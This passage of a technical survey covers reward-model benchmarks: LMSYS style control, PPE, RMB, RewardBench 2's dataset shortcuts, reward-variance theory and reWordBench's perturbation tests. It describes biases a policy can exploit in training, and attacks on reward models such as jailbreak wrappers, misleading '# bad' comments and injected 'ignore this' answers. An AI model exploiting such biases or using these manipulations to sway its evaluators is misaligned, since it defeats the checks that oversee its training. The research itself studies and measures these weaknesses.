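With all four features in the regression, length matters most. Between equally strong models, one unit of normalised length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. LMSYS then ranked the models by $\beta$ alone, which changed the overall order considerably:

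| | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

The two small models lost the most, and the two Claude models gained. LMSYS also writes that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed sixth, though it rose from fourth to third on hard prompts.

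The regression can adjust only for the features it includes. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added, because answers with lists tend to be longer and a regression without length attributes part of length's effect to lists. The length coefficient may likewise include the effects of other omitted features that accompany length, such as tone or useful detail.

This can make the correction too strong. Because every model has its own $\beta$, the regression estimates the effect of length mainly from variation between comparisons of the same two models, such as how often A beats B when A's answer is unusually long. Those long answers may also be A's most thorough ones. If so, the regression attributes the benefit of thoroughness to style and lowers the estimated strength of models that write thorough answers. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, gives the example of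 step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better, and names randomised trials as a future remedy.

Later versions control for more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, though LMArena still calls the analysis observational. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that also controls for loading time, which may influence voters but isn't visible in the answer's text.

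One could fit the same regression separately to the human votes and to a reward model's choices on the same pairs, then compare the two length coefficients. A much larger coefficient for the reward model would suggest that it exaggerates the voters' preference for length. The comparison could still be confounded, because nobody has experimentally changed the length of any answer.

### Nine policies on Chatbot Arena

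The PPE researchers also tested whether their metrics predict the quality of a trained policy. They took nine popular reward models and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer. The rejected answer was the one at a randomly drawn rank, with the same draw for all nine reward models. The researchers trained the policies on these pairs with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena under neutral names for six days in September 2024. Visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models.

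| Reward model used in training | Accuracy on votes | Spearman correlation | Policy's Arena score | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 | 1209 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 | 1203 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 | 1201 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 | 1197 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 | 1185 |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 1178 | 1177 |
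| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 | 1171 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 | 1170 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 | 1170 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 | 1170 |

The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four policies scored slightly below the starting model, but the 95% intervals of roughly ten points either way are consistent with no change.

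Accuracy on the human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of about 0.71 calculated from the table, against −0.05 for the Spearman metric. Among the correctness tests, mathematics was the best predictor. A reward model's weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results for these nine models.

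Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77, along with separate correlations for more than 70 combinations of metric and category. With nine policies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before allowing for the choice among so many combinations. Malik and colleagues later made a comparison with 113 reward models, using best-of-N selection instead of training.

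Visitors to the same website supplied the benchmark's labels and judged the policies, so a preference for long answers could raise both accuracy and Arena scores. The style-controlled scores suggest that length and Markdown account for only a small part of the gains. With style control, the best policy's lead over the starting model shrinks from 38 to 32 points, and the order of the policies hardly changes. Arena scores correlate slightly less with accuracy on the votes, while their correlations with the correctness metrics do not change.

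Nemotron did best on the votes for shorter answers, but the policy trained with it came last and stayed in the bottom group after style control, so resistance to length is not a reliable sign of quality. The experiment also used only one starting model and trained it with DPO, in which the reward model scores a fixed set of answers once. PPO keeps generating new answers to raise the reward, which gives the policy more opportunity to exploit a bias.

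### GPT-4's ratings in RMB

For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used a language model's ratings as labels instead of human votes. Their benchmark covers 49 kinds of request, 37 to test helpfulness and 12 to test harmlessness. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. They removed prompts that a weak model already handled well and collected answers from 14 language models. The paper reports more than 18,000 preference pairs, although its tables add up to 17,131.

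To label the helpfulness answers, GPT-4 Turbo first listed up to five features that a good answer to each prompt should have. It then rated each answer from 1 to 5 by how many of these features it found, with 1 for none, 3 for three and 5 for all. Two answers to the same prompt formed a pair if their ratings differed by less than 2.5 points but were not equal.

This procedure ties the rating to the content of the request, which should make it less arbitrary than a general impression. It may still favour long answers, since each added paragraph could include another feature on the list. Padding lowers the rating only if GPT-4 lists brevity, though its instructions do mention conciseness as one aspect of helpfulness. More generally, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges prioritize style over factual accuracy and safety.

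Three people judged a sample of 200 pairs from RMB and RewardBench to check the labels. They agreed with RMB's labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The disagreements may be random or may reflect preferences particular to GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues note that such model ratings are also common in the datasets developers use to train reward models. A reward model trained on them could score well on RMB partly because it learned the same preferences.

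The researchers tried to reduce the noise by having two large language models vote repeatedly on each pair and giving more weight to pairs where the votes agreed. The weighted scores predicted practical results no better than the unweighted ones. The researchers suspect that the method gives more weight to pairs that are easy for large models. Repeated votes also cannot remove a preference that both models share.

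| | Helpfulness, pairs | Helpfulness, best-of-N | Harmlessness, pairs | Harmlessness, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 77.4% | 60.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 49.7% |

GPT-4o had the best overall score, perhaps partly because it is related to GPT-4, the rater. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from a different developer, matched GPT-4's helpfulness labels more often than GPT-4o did, so that relationship explains at most part of GPT-4o's lead.

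In RMB's best-of-N items, the reward model has to score one winner above every answer on a list of losers, all of which GPT-4 rated lower. Each list has at least two losers, which explains much of the drop from the pair scores. At its pair accuracy for helpfulness, for example, Starling would win two independent comparisons 60% of the time, which is almost exactly its best-of-N score. One long but poor answer on the list is enough to make a reward model with a length bias fail the item. But the same bias would help if GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the longest answers.

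The best-of-N scores were generally better than the pair scores at predicting how well reward models chose among five new answers to prompts from three other evaluations. RewardBench scores predicted this poorly. Zhou and colleagues mixed answers from five small models in some lists, but did not mix answers from large models, because the reward models tended to favour one particular model's answers.

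## RewardBench 2 and its four-answer format

RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, has a format similar to RMB's best-of-N lists. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones. The labels come from checks of correctness, safety or relevance instead of general ratings of quality.

About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished messages that people sent to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the evaluations that developers use to test finished language models. If such a benchmark predicts results on those evaluations, part of the agreement may come from shared questions. Malik's group compared its prompts with twenty common evaluations to rule out such overlap.

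### How the answers came about

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets a stated constraint | Miss the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines the request, at least in part | Comply with it |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the prompt | Respond to altered versions of the prompt |
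| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers | Many incorrect answers |

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Because Ties is much smaller than Focus, one Ties question affects the final score almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

For Factuality, the researchers collected answers from nine language models, which they sometimes told to include subtle errors. One wrong answer about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. GPT-4o labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Items were harder when the wrong answers contained only errors that the models had made unprompted. Reward models may be good at detecting deliberate errors, as the paper suggests, or they may be responding to other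 effects of the instruction to include errors.

In the precise-instructions domain, each prompt ends with a constraint that a program can check, such as an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four answers to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. An attribute like emojis determines the correct answer on only some prompts, so a reward model gains little from always preferring it.

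For mathematics, several models answered each question five times, and the most common answer served as a provisional answer key. Llama 3.1 8B compared the models' answers with this key, and the researchers then checked every item by hand.

The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a language model should decline. Most recent models declined them, so to get wrong answers the researchers had to include weak or deliberately unsafe models and use system prompts that bypass safety training. According to the paper, each item has one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that always preferred refusals would do very well here, but it would fail on the 250 harmless prompts in the original RewardBench.

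Focus builds on the idea behind the trick questions in RewardBench's Chat Hard section. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the wrong answers respond to the rewritten versions. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The researchers checked this method by hand but did not check every item. A rewritten prompt may also call for a longer or more structured answer than the original, so the wrong answers may differ from the right one in form as well as relevance.

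### Ties and the size of score gaps

A typical Ties question asks for a colour of the rainbow. The score combines two tests. Every correct answer must get a higher reward than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose two reward models, D and E, score four answers, of which only brown is wrong:

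| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Lowest correct minus brown | Highest minus lowest correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Model E | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Both models rank the answers correctly, but only model E passes the gap test. Model D would reward a policy more for switching from violet to red, which are both correct, than for switching from brown, which is wrong, to violet.

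Ties therefore uses the size of the rewards, which accuracy ignores. It does not compare rewards between models, because both gaps come from the same model. Multiplying all of model D's rewards by ten would therefore not change the result.

The test of gaps can also detect a smaller bias than a ranking can. Suppose a reward model scores correct answers 2 points higher than incorrect ones and adds a bonus of $b$ for one extra unit of length. A question has a short correct answer, a correct answer one unit longer, and an incorrect answer that is also one unit longer. The two correct answers' scores differ by $b$, and the short correct answer scores $2-b$ more than the incorrect one. The model fails the test of gaps once $b$ reaches 1, but it still ranks both correct answers above the incorrect one until $b$ reaches 2.

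However, a failure does not show what caused it. The answers "red" and "violet" differ in more than length, and a reward model might score "red" higher because people mention it more often.

### Scores under the new format

The revised paper includes some reward models released after the benchmark. These are some of the top scores, in per cent. LMUnit, Gemini and Claude are language models used as judges.

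| | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | PGRM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 88.1 | 96.4 | 89.5 |
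| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 80.5 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

All six date from 2025 or earlier, but *One Bias After Another* still named the Skywork model as the leader in 2026.

Malik's group reports that leading models score 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop may come from the format. If the three comparisons in an item were independent, INF-ORM's 41.9% on precise instructions would mean it wins about 75% of single comparisons. Converting its other domain scores the same way, excluding Ties, gives an average of about 90%, compared with 95.1% on RewardBench. The comparisons are not independent, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

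Each added wrong answer gives a biased reward model another chance to fail. If length is unrelated to correctness, at least one wrong answer will be longer than the right one in half of all pairs but in three quarters of four-answer items. A reward model that always chose the longest answer would therefore score 25% instead of 50%. If right answers tend to be longer, though, the same preference helps the model against all three wrong answers.

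Judges that rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. When the right answer ties for first place, the researchers split the point. Such coarse ratings could also hide a small attribute effect, since a slight preference for headings may not turn an 8 into a 9.

### Shortcuts in the dataset

Whether a preference helps depends on which attributes the right answers have. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose August 2026 search found patterns in five of the six domains, measured their strength with odds ratios. To see how an odds ratio works, take 100 items with 400 answers, of which 100 are right and 300 wrong, and suppose Markdown headers appear in 40 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones:

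| | Right | Wrong | Odds of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With headers | 40 | 60 | 40 / 60 = 0.67 |
| Without headers | 60 | 240 | 60 / 240 = 0.25 |

The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7. A value of 1 would mean that headers are unrelated to the label. The pattern's precision, the share of answers with headers that are correct, is 40%. If headers occurred independently in each answer, a reward model that chose an answer with headers whenever there was one, and otherwise guessed, would score about 37%. That is well above chance, which is 25%, but far below the scores of good reward models.

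| Domain | Significant patterns | Example | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words | Wrong | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | | More than three bullet points | Wrong | 6.11 | 81% |
| Safety | 61 | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Right | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | | Opening with an apology or refusal | Right | 15.6 | 78% |
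| Ties | 195 | Answer much longer than the prompt | Wrong | 2.00 | 84% |
| Mathematics | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Right | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown headers | Right | 2.83 | 47% |
| Precise instructions | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Many of the patterns overlap, so their number is a poor measure of how severe the problem is. For example, Focus has separate entries for answers of more than 300 words and answers of more than 350 words.

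In Focus, the precision of 82% is only seven points above the share of all answers that are wrong, which is 75%. Length is more informative for the shorter answers. The odds ratio and the precision together imply that answers of up to 300 words are right about 58% of the time, compared with 25% for all answers. The rewritten prompts may have read like complete essay questions and drawn longer answers than the originals.

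The odds ratio of 161 needs some care as well. When a pattern never occurs in a wrong answer, the calculation divides by zero, and statisticians commonly add 0.5 to each of the four counts to avoid this. Ravuru and Srivastava set aside 30% of the data for validation, which for Safety would be 135 right and 405 wrong answers. If 22 of the right answers matched the pattern and none of the wrong ones did, the corrected odds ratio would be

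$$\frac{22.5 \times 405.5}{0.5 \times 113.5} \approx 161.$$

The figure may thus depend on only about twenty refusals, and refusing is the correct response to these prompts anyway.

A statistical search cannot separate such cases from real shortcuts. In Ties, one significant pattern was the name of a house from *Harry Potter*, with an odds ratio of 3.6. A question asking for such a house would produce this pattern because the house names would be correct answers. The opening phrase in mathematics may be common in the output of one of the stronger language models that supplied solutions.

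In both Ties and Focus, longer answers are more often wrong, so a reward model that favours length would lose points in these domains, and one that favours brevity would gain points without being any better at judging content. Ravuru and Srivastava see the length patterns in Ties as confirming the link between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues had reported, but that link runs in the opposite direction, since Singhal's reward models gave longer answers higher rewards.

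### Available and used shortcuts

Because Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward model on RewardBench 2, other evidence has to show whether any model uses these shortcuts.

The first Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 96.2% in Focus, apparently without needing the length shortcut. On RM-Bench's chat questions, the same model preferred the more elaborate wrong answer about two thirds of the time, so a dislike of long answers is unlikely to explain its Focus score. It presumably scores off-topic answers so far below the right ones that a bonus for elaborate style seldom changes the ranking. A model can therefore score high in Focus despite a strong style bias, even though the right answers in this domain tend to be plainer.

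Malik's group also trained 120 reward models of its own, which offer another hint. Two collections of preference pairs served as training data. GPT-4o had labelled the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu collection, while the Skywork collection combines 80,000 pairs from existing datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the starting model, the best results were:

| Training data | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|
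| Tülu | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Skywork | 62.5% | 92.3% |
| Both | 74.3% | 90.7% |

A preference for formatting, learned from the Tülu data, would produce the contrast between the first two rows, because right answers in Factuality tend to have headers and wrong answers in Focus tend to be heavily formatted. The last row makes this explanation less plausible, because a reward model trained on both collections does well in both domains, and a change in one fixed preference would be unlikely to produce that result. The two collections most likely also teach different skills.

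The search found no shortcuts in the domain on precise instructions, which is also where every model in the table of top results scores lowest. The lack of shortcuts may contribute to the low scores, but the task itself is also difficult. The domain may still contain shortcuts that the search's simple checks cannot express.

### Predicting best-of-N results

RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects answers. The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 series write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest. Each reward model's average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its selections.

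Many of the 113 models share starting models and training data, so the correlation's 95% confidence interval is wider than the range of about 0.82 to 0.91 that independent models would give. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Of the six domains, Factuality predicted the results best. Focus and Ties predicted them less well, perhaps because none of the seven evaluations directly requires the skills these two domains test.

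The result also depends on the language model that wrote the answers. Malik's group tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to choosing among answers from a fairly weak model.

### Training with PPO and shared lineage

The benchmark is a much weaker guide for reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO, and tested each resulting policy on nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1, and a version its developers trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The table shows six of the 17 reward models.

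| Starting model of the reward model | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork and Tülu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with flipped labels | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tülu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

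Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but policy performance soon stopped improving as reward-model scores rose. Nine reward models that started from Tülu models and had suitable training data scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on RewardBench 2, while the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Within this group, the correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results was about −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models.

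The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 was among the least useful for training. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. A reward model deliberately trained on flipped labels raised the average more, despite scoring 31 points lower on the benchmark. All three reward models based on Llama Instruct were similarly weak for training, and a smaller KL penalty did not fix this.

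Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share a lineage with the policy. The lineage must be fairly close, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though they share a base model and differ only in later training. The prompts matter too, because reward models trained only on Skywork data also produced weaker policies when PPO used Tülu prompts. Lineage made no such difference for best-of-N, where the reward models based on Llama Instruct selected the best answers. Other benchmarks, including RM-Bench and both parts of PPE, showed the same contrast between best-of-N selection and PPO training.

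The paper also reports a bias connected with lineage, though it does not establish why lineage matters. Reward models from three families ranked answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Each family ranked answers from language models in its own family higher than the other families did. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality cannot explain this pattern, but one family might still be better than another at recognising what is good about a certain model's answers. The preference remained when the researchers separated reward models by training data. It was slight, but it means that a benchmark with answers from a single language model could favour reward models from the same family.

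### Equal accuracy and unequal variance

A different explanation for the gap between accuracy and training results comes from the theory of Razin and colleagues. Their central quantity is the reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the answers that a policy is likely to write:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big],$$

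where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's answers to prompt $x$. Suppose a policy writes one of two answers, each half the time. Rewards of 1.8 and 0.6 give a variance of 0.36, whereas rewards of 0.601 and 0.600 give 0.00000025. If the policy writes the first answer 99% of the time, the variance under the first set of rewards falls to about 0.014, although the reward model has not changed. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

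When the variance is low, the training updates almost vanish. The proof shows that low variance also keeps the updates from growing rapidly, so training cannot quickly escape this state.

The theory compares two artificial reward models to prove that an accurate one can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The first ranks all possible answers perfectly but gives nearly equal rewards to every answer the policy is likely to write. The second gives a high reward to a single good answer and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly. The policy can learn that answer quickly because its reward stands out.

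Razin and colleagues also tested reward models that were closer to real ones. They used ArmoRM to represent the true reward and trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Each model was trained with a different share of prompts, from 0% to 100%, that had pairs of answers written by the policy. The other prompts had pairs from an existing dataset. A sixth model ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, but with much smaller differences in reward. They put all rewards on a common scale before computing the variance, because doubling every reward would otherwise quadruple the variance.

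| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

On a benchmark made from the existing dataset, the 50%, 25% and 0% models would score within one point of each other in accuracy. Their variances differ considerably, and the reward that each policy earned from its own reward model grew in exactly the order of the variances. The true reward also rose more slowly with the model that had the perfect ranking than with less accurate models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average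 of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, and the deliberately compressed one strongly influences them.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. The true reward levelled off sooner under the less accurate models and could fall. In a separate test of four public reward models, the least accurate one produced the highest variance for every policy and the fastest growth in its own reward, but not in the true reward. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

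Malik's group did not measure reward variance, so it remains unknown whether low variance explains the poor results of the reward models based on Llama Instruct.

### Performance without attribute effects

Neither accuracy, variance nor a good policy reveals how a reward model responds to a particular attribute. Variance can even come from a bias. If the reward is quality $q$ plus a bonus of $b$ per unit of length $L$, then

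$$\mathrm{Var}(q + bL) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(L) + 2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,L).$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 0.1 among the policy's answers, length has a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. With $b = 0.5$, the total reward variance is 0.35, of which 0.25 comes from length. The policy would learn faster than with an unbiased reward model, but much of what it learned would be to write longer answers.

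A correlation such as 0.87 has a related limitation. It describes differences between reward models, so it could be just as high if all 113 shared the same preference for long answers. Most of the evaluations would not detect that preference either, because six of the seven, all except the chat evaluation, check whether an answer is correct or follows an instruction. A reward model that always picked the longest of several correct solutions would lose no points on a mathematics test, but its users would get longer answers every time.

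## reWordBench and changes that keep the right answer

A shortcut in a benchmark matters only if reward models use it. To test whether they do, researchers can alter the benchmark's items without changing which answer is better, then check whether the reward model still prefers that answer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to the pairs in the original RewardBench.

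### Quotation marks, typing errors and misleading comments

Nine of the changes, which the researchers call controlled, use fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks before and after the prompt and each answer. Another places the right answer before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. A third encodes the prompt in Rot-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and adds an explanation of the code.

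Ten naturalistic changes imitate flaws in real input. They include typing errors, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, repeated translation into Spanish and back, and conversion to speech and back to text. One change replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "е", which a reader cannot tell from the Latin "e" but a computer stores as a different character.

The remaining nine changes target code, mathematics or safety. One adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct Python program and "# good" to every line of the faulty one. Another pastes the faulty program after the correct one, and vice versa. The second program never runs, because the first ends by returning a result. Four changes wrap a dangerous request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to stop a language model from refusing. In mathematics, every correct solution in RewardBench gives its result in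 a box, while every incorrect one gives it under the heading "# Answer". One change swaps these formats.

The measure is the drop in accuracy. If $\tilde{x}$, $\tilde{y}^c$ and $\tilde{y}^r$ are the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer after a change, the drop over the $n$ pairs to which that change applies is

$$\text{drop} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i,y_i^c) > r(x_i,y_i^r)\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[r(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i^c) > r(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{y}_i^r)\big] \Big).$$

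Every pair counts equally, so the figures are not comparable with RewardBench's official scores, which weight its subsets differently.

### Accuracy before and after

The researchers tested seven classifiers and three openly available judges from the top of RewardBench in December 2024, along with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five models before and after some of the changes. Skywork-Critic is a prompted judge, and the others are classifiers.

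| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | URM 8B | QRM 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 71 → 74 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Right answer before the prompt | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 71 → 68 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 75 → 65 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 75 → 55 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
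| "# bad" on the right program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 70 → 18 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| "# bad" on both programs | 93 → 93 | 86 → 89 | 70 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Other program pasted below | 93 → 15 | 86 → 13 | 70 → 21 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |
| Mathematics formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 55 → 53 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |

A GRM model with 3 billion parameters had the largest drop in accuracy, from 96% to 10%, when the comments contradicted the code. Self-taught-evaluator, a judge with 70 billion parameters, fell from 91% to 8% under one of the jailbreaks, so larger models were not reliably more robust. After 18 of the 28 changes, the classifier that had been most accurate no longer was.

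Many of these scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so in those cases the reward models chose the wrong answer much more often than the right one. After the pasting change, both answers contain the same two programs in opposite orders. Skywork-Reward preferred the answer that starts with the faulty program in 85% of pairs, possibly because it gives more weight to the code at the end.

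Swapping the formats directly tests whether a reward model uses the format of the result as a shortcut for recognising correct solutions. Skywork-Reward lost 22 points of accuracy, so it had relied partly on this shortcut. InternLM2 lost none, although the same shortcut was available to it.

### Changed rankings and hidden shifts

Stratified accuracy compares different pairs, which may differ in difficulty. reWordBench uses the same pairs before and after a change, so a drop in accuracy shows that the change altered some rankings. But the drop is a net figure, so it is zero if a change turns ten right rankings wrong and ten wrong ones right. QRM's accuracy even rose by 21 points when both programs had "# bad" on every line.

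A drop in accuracy, like accuracy itself, does not measure the size of the effect on the reward. In the Python pairs, for example, the two programs are nearly identical, so their rewards may already have been close. A modest change in reward caused by a comment could then lower accuracy by 71 points.

If a change moves both rewards equally, the drop does not register it at all. Suppose a reward model gives these rewards to two answers, first as they are and then in quotation marks, with the prompt unchanged:

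| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| In quotation marks | 0.4 | −0.8 | 1.2 |

The quotation marks lower each reward by 1.4, but the right answer scores higher with or without them, so accuracy does not drop. The shift matters when an answer with quotation marks is compared to one without, as can happen in best-of-N selection. The wrong answer without quotation marks, at 0.6, then scores higher than the right answer with them, at 0.4. RM-Bench includes such mixed comparisons, whereas most reWordBench changes apply to both answers.

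The comments on the Python programs show the same limitation in real data. Skywork-Reward responds to at least one of the comments, because its accuracy fell to 22% when the comments on the two programs differed. But its accuracy stayed at 93% when both programs had "# bad", which on its own might suggest that it ignores comments.

Wu and colleagues also found that some changes shifted the rewards by a large amount but hardly affected accuracy, so they regard the drops in accuracy as a lower bound on the problem. A large shift is not necessarily a problem, however, because many changes alter the prompt as well as the answers. A shift caused by the prompt alone is harmless if it is the same for every answer.

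### Damaged answers

A drop in accuracy counts against a reward model only if the better answer is still better after the change. This is partly why reWordBench measures rankings. Adding quotation marks may make an answer slightly worse, but it affects both answers in the same way, so their order should hold.

Other changes can alter the meaning of the text or affect the right and wrong answers unequally. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the right answer is "Dolphin and shark." Conversion to speech and back turned this into "Dolphin in Shark.", which no longer answers the question properly. Translation turned the request into a statement that begins "It names two animal species". The paraphrase kept the right answer at three words but lengthened the wrong one from 8 words to 14, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher could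 change its ranking because of length. Reber and colleagues' method avoids some of this ambiguity by targeting one named attribute at a time.

Some of the controlled changes are also imperfect. The printed example of Rot-2, which shifts letters by two places, wrongly gives the shift as 13. Comments that call a program bad do not affect how it runs, but a reader might still reasonably prefer code without them.

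For translation, speech conversion and word deletion, the researchers required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the numerical representations of the old and new text. They retried when a result fell short and dropped the pair after ten failures. The damaged examples show that this threshold is lenient. The researchers also checked a small number of changed texts by hand and judged them reasonable, but they acknowledge that the machine-written changes are not strictly guaranteed to keep the same meaning.

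The large drops from swapped formats and look-alike letters are harder to blame on damaged answers, because the words stay the same. But look-alike letters are rare in ordinary chatbot output, so a policy is less likely to encounter that weakness than a reward model's sensitivity to ordinary paraphrase.

### Training on paraphrases

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar rewards. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset with numerical ratings, and had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each answer $y$ as $\tilde{y}$. For a rating $s$, training minimises the average of

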